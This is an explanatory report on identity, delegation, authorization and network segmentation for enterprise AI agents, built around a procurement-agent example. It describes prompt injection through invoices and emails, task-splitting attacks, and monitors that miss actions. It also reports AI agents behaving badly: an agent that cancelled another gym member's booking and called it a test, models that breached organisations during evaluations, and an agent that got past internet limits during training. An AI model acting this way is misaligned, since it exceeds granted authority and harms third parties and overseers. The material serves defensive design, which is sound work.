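When the company replaces the agent, it has to remove the registry entry, stop issuing certificates and close the agent's accounts in all five systems, because any account left open can still be used after the agent is gone. Booth and colleagues suggest using the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard that automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. Only 12% of respondents in a report on identity security had automated the life cycle of machine identities, according to Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for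 2026 is shifting under pressure*.

Much of this already works. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE, OAuth and a related standard together in production. A draft proposal to combine such standards for agents is less mature. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

Even a complete set of credentials identifies only the software. Otsuka and colleagues write that a workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". The agent that ended its email with a rhyme about envelopes could have passed attestation, held a fresh certificate and signed the request correctly.

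### Are agents a separate class of identity?

Companies already manage service accounts and API keys, so they could treat agents the same way. *AI Agents and Identity Security* (Thiemann, 2026) describes a survey of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America, which the research firm Omdia conducted between 7 and 15 January 2026. BeyondTrust, which sells identity security products, sponsored the survey, and respondents received cash or something equivalent for taking part.

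TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents*, by Omdia analyst Todd Thiemann, reports that a "slight majority" of identity leaders considered agents a distinct category, but doesn't give the percentage. Thiemann shares this view because agents make decisions and are less predictable than service accounts, and he expects more people to adopt it.

By contrast, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), published the same month, found that organisations largely viewed AI identities in the same way as traditional non-human ones. The two surveys may have differed in their questions and respondents, so together they suggest only that the profession hasn't reached agreement.

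Omdia's figures on priorities are probably more useful. Among respondents, 42% were prioritising the ability to manage agents' whole life cycle, but only 21% were prioritising the ability to understand who their human owners are. A company could classify its agents correctly and still not know whom to ask about the double payment.

Otsuka and colleagues separate four things a company might be identifying, which people tend to mix up: the trained model, the agent someone configured from it, the copy running now, and the authority somebody has delegated to it. For the procurement agent, the model may last for months, the configuration until someone edits the instructions, the running copy for one invoice, and the buyer's delegation until she withdraws it or it expires. Most difficult cases arise because one of these changes while another stays the same.

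### Short-lived agents and sub-agents

The company might start a new copy of the procurement agent for each invoice and delete it four minutes later. Registering every copy by hand would take longer than the work. With SPIFFE, the company registers the configuration once, and thousands of copies can each receive their own identity when they start.

The credentials should expire when the copy of the agent stops running. NIST says that not everyone who deploys short-lived agents realises this. A 24-hour token would stay valid for 23 hours and 56 minutes after a four-minute agent finished. But the records have to be kept long after the agent finishes, because the accountant doesn't find the payment until a week later.

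In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked, among other questions, whether the details in an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of the responses and is still taking comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

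Suppose the procurement agent starts a sub-agent to compare contract terms and lets it use the procurement agent's token. The contract repository will record the procurement agent as the reader, because the sub-agent is impersonating that agent. With proper delegation, the log would name the buyer, the procurement agent and the sub-agent. OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. For longer chains, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every system in the chain verify which person started it. Limiting what each token permits, and so how much authority each step passes on, is a separate problem.

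*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes linking each delegation to the user's face. When the user assigns a task, a camera captures their face, and the system combines their facial features with the agent's identifier and the task's limits to form a delegation token. Before the agent can act, an identity service must recover the identifier and limits from the token, which it can do only if the face in the token is close enough to the one on file. In a test on a standard set of photographs, the system accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones.

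Any sub-agent created partway through a task needs another token from the user. Benjamin and colleagues suggest asking her only for critical tasks. That seems sensible, since a buyer who has to scan her face whenever the agent divides up a job may prefer to compare the contracts herself. Their basic design also stores the face data unencrypted, although they say other techniques can protect it. If that data is stolen, the company can't issue a replacement, as it could for a stolen private key.

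### Laptops and customers

A company has the most control over an agent's identity when the agent runs on its own servers. Many employees instead install agents on their laptops, where an agent typically runs under the employee's local account. NIST criticises this practice because the agent can then impersonate the employee and use everything she can reach. The operating system cannot distinguish the agent's commands from those she typed. Running agents locally also encourages people to store long-lived credentials in files, and local agents are hard to register centrally because the IT department may not know they exist.

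NIST doesn't expect local agents to disappear. It recommends running them inside a hardened harness (the program that connects a model to its tools) or a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. A sandbox limits the files and programs the agent can touch, but it won't help much with identity if the employee pastes her finance password into it. The agent still needs its own credentials for the systems it calls.

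A customer's agent is an even harder case because the company didn't install it and doesn't know who did. For example, a customer's agent might log in to the paper supplier's online shop with her password and order forty boxes of envelopes, when she says she wanted four. The shop's log shows only her account, so the shop may have no reliable way to tell whether she or her agent placed the order.

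The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking at ways to issue agents with authenticators bound to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases. Booth and colleagues left out agents from untrusted outside sources in the first stage of NIST's project. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets an agent publish a signed card with its name, skills and login requirements. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the operator writes this card and no third party verifies its contents.

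If shops banned agents, customers who find them useful would have a reason to disguise them. NIST argues that the secure way to authorise an agent also has to be the easy way, or people will keep sharing their passwords. A shop that offered customers an easy way to do this would at least learn which orders came from agents.

### Is it the same agent after an update?

A purchasing clerk is still the same employee after a training course. It's less clear whether a procurement agent is still the same agent after the company switches it to another model, rewrites its instructions or clears its memory. Its name, owner and accounts may be unchanged, but it might handle the same invoice differently.

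Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that builds a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity. Any change to the model then invalidates the identity, which would stop someone from secretly substituting another model under a trusted name. But the hash doesn't cover the agent's memory, which can change with every run, or the supplier emails the agent reads. If it did, the agent would need a new identity whenever its memory changed or it read a new email.

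The company is probably better off keeping one name for the agent and recording a version alongside it. The name lets the accountant trace a year of payments to one agent and one owner. The version shows which model and instructions the agent was using when it approved the double payment. The company should review what the agent may do whenever it gets a new model, new instructions or a new tool, even though its name stays the same. This works only if the company knows about the change. A model developer that hosts the model on its own servers could update it without telling customers, and the procurement agent would still pass attestation because the software in its container hadn't changed.

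## How can an agent's authority be limited to one task?

Once the finance system knows which agent is calling and for whom, it still has to decide what the agent may do. The buyer's own rights are too broad, because she may approve hundreds of payments and asked for only one. The agent's permissions are also too broad, since the company chose them to cover every purchase the agent might handle. A safer rule allows only what three sets of permissions have in common:

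effective authority = the user's rights ∩ the agent's ceiling ∩ the grant for this task

An agent's ceiling is the most the organisation lets it do for anyone. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a grant as the part of a user's authority that she delegates to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's limits.

Suppose the buyer may approve payments up to $50,000, the agent may enter payments up to $10,000, and the grant for this task covers one invoice for $4,200. The agent can then pay only $4,200, the smallest of the three amounts. If the finance system ignored the user's rights, a trainee who may approve only $500 could get the agent to pay the invoice. Without the agent's $10,000 ceiling, a careless grant could let it pay as much as $50,000. Without the task grant, a planted instruction could lead the agent to pay another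 invoice of up to $10,000.

### The invoice with new bank details

Now suppose the invoice arrives with a new bank account number, and the email explains that the paper supplier has switched banks. This may be true, or a criminal may have written the email. The payment passes all three amount limits either way, because the amount is still $4,200.

The grant therefore has to specify the payee as well as the amount. It could allow one payment of $4,200 for this invoice, made by Friday to the account the company already has on file. It would not cover a payment to the new account or a second payment to the old one.

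The account number in the grant can't come from the invoice. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that helps an agent choose within its grant and information that would expand the grant. In their example, an agent can use a trusted directory to find out how to reach Alice, an approved recipient. If a document says to copy in Bob, who isn't approved, someone with the authority to add recipients must decide whether to add him. Similarly, the agent can take the amount requested from an invoice, but a change of bank account needs approval from someone who may change supplier records, preferably after phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

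*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies had this problem before they had agents, since a person can also release a payment to an account that changed after the invoice was approved. The paper's protocol calculates a digest from the payer, payee, destination, amount and other details, and ties the approval to it. Any material change produces a different digest, which the approval doesn't cover. Blackburn and his colleagues run ChainIT, the company behind the protocol, and their paper describes the protocol's design.

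A precise grant can still lose its details on the way to the system that enforces it. In another example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the software turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. ℰ gives everything those controls let the agent do, α translates this into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is what the policy permits. The controls must not let the agent do anything the policy forbids. If the finance system receives only a general permission to enter payments, a payment to the new account violates this condition even though the credential is valid.

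### How much access does the task need?

How much access a task needs depends on how the agent does it. To check the invoice, the procurement agent could read one contract itself or send the whole contract folder to an outside analysis service. If the company considers only the second plan, it may find that every permission is necessary for that plan and still disclose all of its prices.

Zhou and Zhang therefore propose that the agent look for a plan π that does the job well enough and whose required permissions A(π) all fall within its current grant G. If no such plan exists, the agent can ask for a specific extension or offer a more modest result. Because an agent may not know what it needs until it has looked around, they suggest one grant for limited exploration and a separate approval for anything more. This partly answers Booth and colleagues' question about how to set least privilege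 for an unpredictable agent.

### One payment through two agents

Suppose the procurement agent passes the payment to a second agent, which enters payments in the finance system. Several standards can limit what each agent may do. Most come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth.

| Mechanism | What it lets the company control | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
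| OAuth scopes | Which kinds of action a token permits | Finished standard |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Details such as the amount and payee | Finished standard |
| Audience restriction | Which system may accept the token | Finished standard |
| Token exchange | Who is acting for whom | Finished standard |
| Transaction tokens | What context travels through a chain of calls | Draft |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Which outside services a program may connect to | Draft |
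| AuthZEN | Whether current policy allows a particular request | Published specification of the OpenID Foundation |
| MCP authorization | How agents get and use tokens for MCP servers | Released in July 2026, but relies on a draft of OAuth 2.1 |

The procurement agent starts with a token that has a scope, a short label such as "enter payments". The scope lets the finance system refuse a request to delete a supplier, but it doesn't include the amount the buyer intended to pay, $4,200, or the account. Rich Authorization Requests add structured details that can include both. NIST says concern about fixed, coarse scopes led to this standard. The details limit the agent only if the finance system checks them.

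If the procurement agent gave its own token to the payment agent, the payment agent would have all of the procurement agent's permissions. With token exchange, an authorization server can instead issue a new token with fewer permissions. Audience restriction ties the new token to the finance system, so the contract repository would reject it.

The payment agent may call several internal services before it enters the payment, and transaction tokens carry information about the original request through those calls. NIST says work on these tokens aims to help ensure that authority narrows as agents delegate it. But Prakash (2026) says in *AIP* that the draft version for agents sets no rules for narrowing authority, so a service receives the same authority as its caller. Prakash is promoting a different design, but a company should still check whether a product narrows authority before relying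 on its transaction tokens to do so.

If another company runs the finance system, the agent needs a token that company accepts. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes getting one through the identity provider that the finance system already trusts for single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many services. The version published in May expires on 22 November 2026 unless a newer one replaces it.

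When the request reaches the finance system, AuthZEN provides a standard way to send the request's details to the company's policy decision point and receive a decision. The company can then use the same decision point for payments, emails and contracts, instead of writing separate rules into each system.

MCP combines several of these mechanisms. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), requires an agent's software to name the MCP server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on the tokens it receives. An MCP server in front of the finance system therefore needs a separate token to call that system.

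However, authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules don't cover every connection. A server that runs on the same machine as the agent and exchanges text with it directly should instead take its credentials from its environment. On an employee's laptop, those credentials could be the employee's own.

MCP can also cause permissions to accumulate. If a token doesn't permit an action, the agent's software can request a new token, which is called step-up authorization. Under the specification, this request should combine the permissions the software requested before with the ones it needs now, so that the agent doesn't lose permission to read a contract when it gets permission to amend one. But an agent that works through ten tasks in one session could finish with the permissions for all ten. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this rule as a way to support long-running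 work. To limit each task separately, a company would need to start each one with a new authorization.

### Why authority must shrink at each step

Suppose the payment agent serves the whole company and may enter payments up to $100,000. If the finance system checks only that agent's permissions, the procurement agent can exceed its own $10,000 limit by asking the payment agent to pay, which would make the payment agent a confused deputy.

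To prevent this, each agent in the chain should receive no more authority than the agent before it had, and preferably only what its part of the task needs. Researchers call this attenuation. The payment agent would get permission to make one $4,200 payment but not to read the contract, so someone who hijacked it couldn't use it to read the company's prices.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that OAuth is poorly suited to chains of delegation. A company can issue nested tokens, but each token's contents are fixed, and an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. They prefer to limit which resources an agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets, and to attach conditions to each delegation. Their system adds these limits to a company's existing access rules.

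Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses cryptographic signatures to stop agents from passing on broader permissions than they received. The buyer's system signs a first block containing the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and how many times agents may pass the task on. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with the next agent's name, its permissions and a reason. The verifier rejects any block that widens the permissions in the previous one. An agent can add these restrictions without contacting an authorization server. In one of Prakash's examples, a budget of $5.00 falls to $0.50 for a research agent and $0.10 for its helper.

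The checks are fast. In Prakash's tests, AIP added 0.22 milliseconds to an MCP call that took 0.30 milliseconds without authentication. In ten runs of a two-agent task using Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. The MCP test ran on a single machine, so it left out ordinary network delays. Even so, the added delay is unlikely to be a good reason to skip such checks.

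AIP rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried, 100 of each of six types. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six types. The other two, passing a task on too many times and delegating without giving a reason, break rules that AIP itself introduced. The result is good evidence that the software follows its design, but weaker evidence of how well it would withstand attackers who look for flaws in that design. Prakash also says the tokens are not meant to prevent harmful use of permitted tools.

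Attenuation doesn't limit what several agents do in total. AIP's budgets cap individual tokens, and the verifier doesn't subtract what agents have already spent. If the procurement agent gives each of two payment agents a token for $4,200, both can pay the invoice and the company loses $4,200. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang suggest that agents reserve part of a shared limit before they act. The system has to check the limit and make the reservation in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't reserve the same money.

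Retries can cause double payments too. If the finance system doesn't reply, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. Conventional software can retry with the same identifier, which lets the finance system recognise a duplicate. But an agent might rethink the job, split the payment in two or use another tool, and the identifier may change. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the first request and treating its amount as possibly spent until someone finds out what happened.

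### Why a decision made at start-up goes stale

Suppose the procurement agent passes every check when it starts work at nine. By eleven, the buyer has moved to another department, a colleague has put the paper supplier's account on hold, and another agent has spent the rest of the budget. A token issued at nine may still be valid, but the reasons for issuing it no longer hold. Tallam (2026) notes in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that this can happen in normal operation, without an attacker.

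Ibrahim and Li would check each request against the agent's identity and its authority at that moment. The finance system could then refuse the payment at eleven because the account had been put on hold, even though the agent was authorized to make it at nine.

Short-lived tokens reduce the problem, but a fast agent can still make many requests before its token expires. If an agent makes v requests per second and its token stays valid for T seconds after someone withdraws permission, it can make up to v·T unauthorised requests. At two requests per second, a five-minute token allows up to 600. A token that expires after 20 requests allows at most 20, however fast the agent works. Tallam reports that Parakhin's proposal to limit tokens by request count reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120. For payments, even 20 unauthorised requests are too many, so the finance system should check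 every payment request.

Withdrawing permission also can't undo everything. As Zhou and Zhang explain, withdrawal can stop an agent from reading a contract again, but the prices may already be in the agent's memory or in an email to a supplier. Cancelling an agent's token doesn't cancel a payment the agent has already submitted.

Checks on individual requests can also miss harm that comes from several permitted ones. Tallam cites an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking subtasks that together break a company's policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. A monitor that records how tool calls depend on one another may help. In a separate study Tallam cites, such a monitor raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

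Zhou and Zhang also identify several problems that existing designs don't solve well. When an agent summarises a conversation, it may mix a manager's approval with a supplier's claim and lose track of who had the authority to decide. A tool can start sending data to an outside service without changing its name or inputs, so an existing permission may come to cover something nobody approved. They want tests to measure which unauthorised actions an agent could have taken, because an agent that behaves well in a test may still hold a token that would let it empty an account.

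### When should a person approve?

If the paper supplier really has changed banks, somebody has to approve the new account. Blackburn and colleagues would require human approval for a new payee, a changed destination, a higher amount or an irreversible payment. Zhou and Zhang would ask a person when an agent needs more authority or when it's unclear whether its grant covers an action. The buyer shouldn't have to approve the original payment again at every step, since she requested it and its details haven't changed.

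Approval becomes less useful when an agent asks for it too often. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people get used to clicking "allow" to keep an agent working. It compares this with a known attack on login systems, in which criminals send someone repeated login requests until that person approves one. The comparison is reasonable, but NIST doesn't give figures for how often people approve agents' requests without thinking, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

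Tallam reports that one delegation protocol allowed 79.5% of actions, blocked 14.4% and referred 6.1% to a person. At that rate, an agent that attempts 500 actions a day would interrupt someone about 30 times. That might be manageable for one agent, but a buyer with five such agents would get about 150 requests a day. The figures don't measure how carefully people review these requests.

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that supports Model Context Protocol (MCP), warns that constant prompts lead people to approve requests blindly. One way to reduce the number of requests is to use an extension described in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. It lets an IT or security team decide which MCP servers employees can use, so that employees don't have to authorise each one themselves. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced in June that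 the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. The extension builds on the Identity Assertion grant, which is still a draft. It controls which servers an agent may connect to, but the company still needs rules for individual payments.

NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a planned set of actions. A buyer could approve the whole process of checking and paying an invoice, and the agent would ask again only if it needed to depart from the plan.

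Another option is to let a second model decide which actions are safe. Tallam cites a test of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In deliberately ambiguous scenarios, the system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. It probably does better in everyday use, where fewer cases are ambiguous, but a company would most want a person to decide the ambiguous ones.

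The person also needs to see what she is approving. Zhou and Zhang recommend that a request explain what extra access it would allow and whether a less intrusive option exists. If the agent writes this explanation, a planted instruction could distort it. The finance system should therefore display the payee, account and amount from the payment it is about to make. Blackburn and colleagues warn that two people can approve payment details on a screen that don't match those in the file the company later sends.

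### The gym booking

In August 2026, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that a man named Andrew had asked an AI agent to book him a morning class at his gym. He was testing OpenClaw, a popular agent program, with Anthropic's Claude, according to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*. The agent booked a class much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent removed the person in first place and told Andrew it had done so as a test. This moved him up to third, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026). The agent couldn't put the other person back when Andrew asked it to.

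In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) writes that he had used this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks about "AI genies". The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published advice on the case the day after the news report. ASD calls the behaviour specification gaming: finding a shortcut that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with what the user intended. It recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services. A prompt asking Andrew whether to remove another member from the list would probably have been enough.

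Ordinary access control should have stopped the agent as well. Andrew had no right to cancel another member's place, so the action was outside the first of the three sets in the rule. The booking service accepted the cancellation because it had no safeguard against one user cancelling another's reservation, as Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains. ASD therefore advises businesses that offer online services to check their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

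But suppose a receptionist at the gym asked her own agent to find a regular customer a place in a full class. Receptionists may cancel anyone's booking, the gym lets the agent manage bookings, and the task allows changes to the list for this class. The agent could remove another customer without exceeding any of these three limits. Engadget asks whether Andrew was supposed to tell his agent not to hack anything or kick anyone off the list. The receptionist could restrict her agent to filling empty places, but she would have to think of this before it started. If the agent could also send messages, it might still create an empty place by falsely telling a customer that the class had moved to Thursday.

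## Does network segmentation still work when an agent connects the segments?

A precise grant should stop the procurement agent from paying the wrong account, but the grant may be too broad, and any program can have flaws. Segmentation limits how far the damage spreads when another control fails. Suppose the company keeps its mail server, contract repository and finance system in separate segments divided by a firewall, a device or program that passes or blocks network traffic according to rules, usually based on where a connection starts and ends. One rule lets the finance system look up approvers in the staff directory. Another blocks every connection from the mail server to the finance system, so a criminal who takes over the mail server can read the mail but can't reach the payments.

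A firewall between segments doesn't restrict traffic inside them, so an attacker who breaks into one finance server could still try all the others. Micro-segmentation puts rules around each server or application, so the server that prints payslips can't connect to the one that sends payments, even though both belong to finance.

Zero trust adds a check on who is requesting access. In NIST's zero trust architecture (SP 800-207), the policy decision point consists of a policy engine, which decides whether to allow access, and a policy administrator, which makes the enforcement point open or close the connection. Access lasts for one session, and permission to use one resource doesn't carry over to another. NIST treats micro-segmentation as one way to build such a system.

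Agents also need to be segmented from one another. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent sorts customer support tickets, and an attacker takes over a scheduling component the agent uses. Because the company has segmented its agents poorly, the attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Better segmentation should have confined the damage to support tickets.

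### How data crosses inside the agent

Now the company puts the procurement agent in its own segment and adds five firewall rules that let the agent connect to the five systems it uses. All the existing rules stay in force, including the one that separates the mail server from the finance system. Then the paper supplier writes to ask whether the company would accept a higher price.

| Step | Connection | What the checkpoints establish |
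|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the paper supplier's email | Agent to mail server | This agent may read this mailbox |
| The agent looks up what a rival charges | Agent to contract repository | This agent may read contracts |
| The model writes a reply that mentions the rival's price | Agent to model | This agent may use this model |
| The agent sends the reply | Agent to mail server | This agent may send mail |

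The rival's price has gone from the contract repository to an outsider, and the rules allowed every connection involved. The contract repository never connected to the mail server. The agent combined the two pieces of information internally, where no firewall operates.

Micro-segmentation doesn't help here because the agent needs each of these connections for its ordinary work. Zero trust checks the requests more thoroughly, but reading a contract and answering a supplier are both reasonable tasks for a procurement agent. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission at one boundary doesn't establish permission at the next, so an agent that may read a document may not be allowed to send it to someone. The mail server can't apply that distinction because it has no record of where the sentence about the price came from. NIST SP 800-207 warned in 2020 that an attacker might induce a software agent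 to perform a task that the attacker has no right to perform, though the warning was about agents that manage security settings.

Segmentation still blocks many connections. The procurement agent can't connect to the payroll server because no rule allows it. Malware on the mail server can't move directly to the finance system. If the firewall also restricts outbound traffic, nobody can get the agent to upload the contract folder to an unknown address.

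A firewall can't assess the meaning of an approved call. A reply containing "another supplier charges $38 a box" looks like any other email. Software that scans outgoing mail might catch a copied contract, but it would probably miss one price in a friendly sentence. There are sixteen paths through the procurement agent, and segmentation closes only those the company can do without.

### Narrowing what the agent can reach

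Companies can adapt segmentation to agents in several ways, each with its own costs.

To sandbox the procurement agent, the company could run it in one container and each of its tools in another. The tools need confining because they are programs too, and if a currency converter opens its own connection to the internet, a check on the agent's tool calls won't reveal it. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that work below the level of tool calls. AgentBound confines the processes of MCP servers, and ceLLMate intercepts the web requests of agents that use a browser. Most of the work is in the setup, because somebody has to determine which files and connections each tool needs, and which web requests correspond to an action such as making a purchase. The sandbox still has to let the agent call the finance system, so it won't prevent a wrong payment.

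An outbound allow-list specifies the addresses that the agent's segment may contact, and the firewall blocks everything else. This stops the agent from sending data to a stranger's server or loading an image from an unknown website. However, an administrator has to maintain the list. When a new supplier asks customers to fetch invoices from its website, the agent can't do so until the administrator adds the address. The six agencies warn that incomplete or outdated lists can also leave an agent with more access than anyone intended.

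The procurement agent's list has to include the mail server, which can deliver to any address. The company therefore also needs a list of approved recipients, and even that wouldn't stop the agent from sending the rival's price to the paper supplier. The agencies suggest a human checkpoint for outbound network traffic, but if the agent answers forty suppliers a day, this would return much of the work to the buyers.

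All of the agent's tool calls pass through a program called a tool gateway. Unlike a firewall, it can read the contents of a call. It could let the agent reply only to the address that wrote to it, or pay only into the bank account on file. Progent, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks the arguments of each call against a policy and requires approval before the policy can expand. Other systems in the survey also take earlier calls into account. A gateway that does this could hold any outgoing email once the agent has read a rival's contract.

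That rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also hold a reply that only confirms a delivery date. Somebody also has to write rules for every tool and update them as the tools change. If the gateway goes down, the agent stops working. The gateway's rules don't apply to a tool that reaches the finance system by another route, so the firewall has to close every other route.

A company can also use separate agents for separate domains and check what they pass to each other, as the six agencies recommend. For example, one agent reads the supplier mailbox and fills in a form with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. An ordinary program checks that the supplier exists and that the amount is a number, then gives the form to a second agent that enters payments. The form has no field that could carry a hidden sentence from the email to the second agent. The sentence could still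 make the first agent fill in a wrong amount, so the second agent has to compare the amount with the contract. The company also loses any information that doesn't fit the form, such as a request to split the order between two deliveries, and it has two agents to maintain.

The agencies also want agents to run in enclaves with no write access to logs, and a person to review any request to delete log records. In such an enclave, the agent that an insider asked to clean up the firewall logs could not have deleted them. This only prevents tampering with the evidence. It is fairly cheap, but the company has to pay for storage and protect the logs, which may contain the same prices and account numbers as the systems they record.

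### Boundaries need testing

All of these controls depend on the boundaries being where the company thinks they are. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a training run had got past limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

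Neither case shows how often an office agent would cross a boundary, since Anthropic's models were taking cybersecurity tests and OpenAI's was still in training. But each company relied on a boundary that failed, even though both know far more about agents than most of their customers do, so a network diagram is weak evidence that a boundary exists.

The six agencies recommend regular assessments of whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including barriers to communication. They also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations, so testing the barrier separately from the agent makes sense. An engineer can start an ordinary program inside the agent's sandbox, try to open a connection that the rules forbid, and repeat the test whenever the network changes. The test takes minutes and doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

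### Segmentation applied to data

Even when a boundary passes every test, the agent can still carry the rival's price across it. Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, addresses this by labeling the data itself. The label records where the data came from or who may read it, and stays with the data through each step of processing. A program checks the label against a policy before the data leaves or influences an important action.

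A language model mixes everything it reads, so if it reads two contracts and writes a paragraph, nothing reliably shows which words came from which contract. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, handle this by controlling what the main model reads.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that Willison praised, builds on his own earlier proposal to use two models, one with tools and one without. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it separates an agent's plan from the data it handles. If the buyer asks for the paper supplier's invoice to be checked and paid, it works as follows:

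1. The buyer's request goes to a privileged model, which hasn't read the invoice and never will. It writes a short Python program: fetch the email, extract the amount, fetch the contract price, and enter the payment if the two agree.
2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, fetches the email and stores its text in a variable. The privileged model can refer to this variable by name but can't read it.
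3. To extract the amount, the program passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and which other values it depends on.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against the company's policies. One policy might forbid an email that contains anything derived from private data unless its recipient may read that data.

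Suppose the email contains a hidden request to pay a second invoice. The request may well mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools. The hidden text also can't add a second payment to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the email.

The hidden text can still change the data, for example by leading the quarantined model to report an amount of $8,400 instead of $4,200. It can also influence which branch of the program runs, for instance by making the amounts appear to disagree so that the company doesn't pay. The policies in the fifth step exist partly for such cases, so CaMeL protects a company much less if nobody writes them.

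*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, the agent made a payment based on instructions in a document, a kind of attack that CaMeL's designers had excluded from their threat model. The other hardly counts, because the agent only quoted a hotel review word for word and the benchmark wrongly scored the quotation as following an instruction.

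Later tests are less encouraging about how many tasks agents can complete under CaMeL. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the share of tasks completed fell sharply. With the checks off, some injections got through. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial asset management tasks, in which a lead agent divided the work among specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

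The privileged model has to commit to a plan before it sees any data, which provides the protection but also causes most of these failures. If an invoice contains a note saying "see the corrected version attached", an ordinary agent can open the attachment, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for attachments. CaMeL also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the company has to document its tools more thoroughly. Kim and colleagues see a general trade-off between flexibility and security in agents, and CaMeL gives up a lot of flexibility.

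### How FIDES works

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. It gives each piece of data two labels (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and its permitted readers are only those who may read both:

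readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The buyers and the paper supplier may read the paper supplier's contract. The buyers and the rival may read the rival's contract. Only the buyers may read a message that draws on both. FIDES allows the agent to send a message only if

recipients ⊆ readers

so it would block the reply that mentions the rival's price. A reply based only on the paper supplier's own contract would go through, whereas the gateway that held all mail after the agent had read a rival's contract might have stopped it.

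Under a second policy, FIDES permits actions with consequences, such as payments, only if the agent chose them based on trusted data. A simple version of this policy makes an agent nearly useless, because once the model reads one supplier's email, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the agent can't enter any more payments.

FIDES therefore hides untrusted data from the model. The model receives only a variable name in place of the email's text, much as in CaMeL. It can pass the variable to a tool, and the policy can set different rules for each part of the call. For example, the company could require a trusted payee for every payment but let the reference text come from the invoice. Trusted data stays visible, so the model can still use it to plan.

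When an agent can't continue without knowing what an email contains, it can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. The answer to "Is this an invoice?" is then too short to carry hidden instructions, so a policy may let the agent act on it. But Zhou and Zhang point out that a yes or no can still decide something important, even when its source has no authority to decide it. For example, a criminal could write an email that leads the model to answer yes to "Has the supplier changed its bank account?"

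Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo's four simulated environments with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent with the same policy checks served as a comparison.

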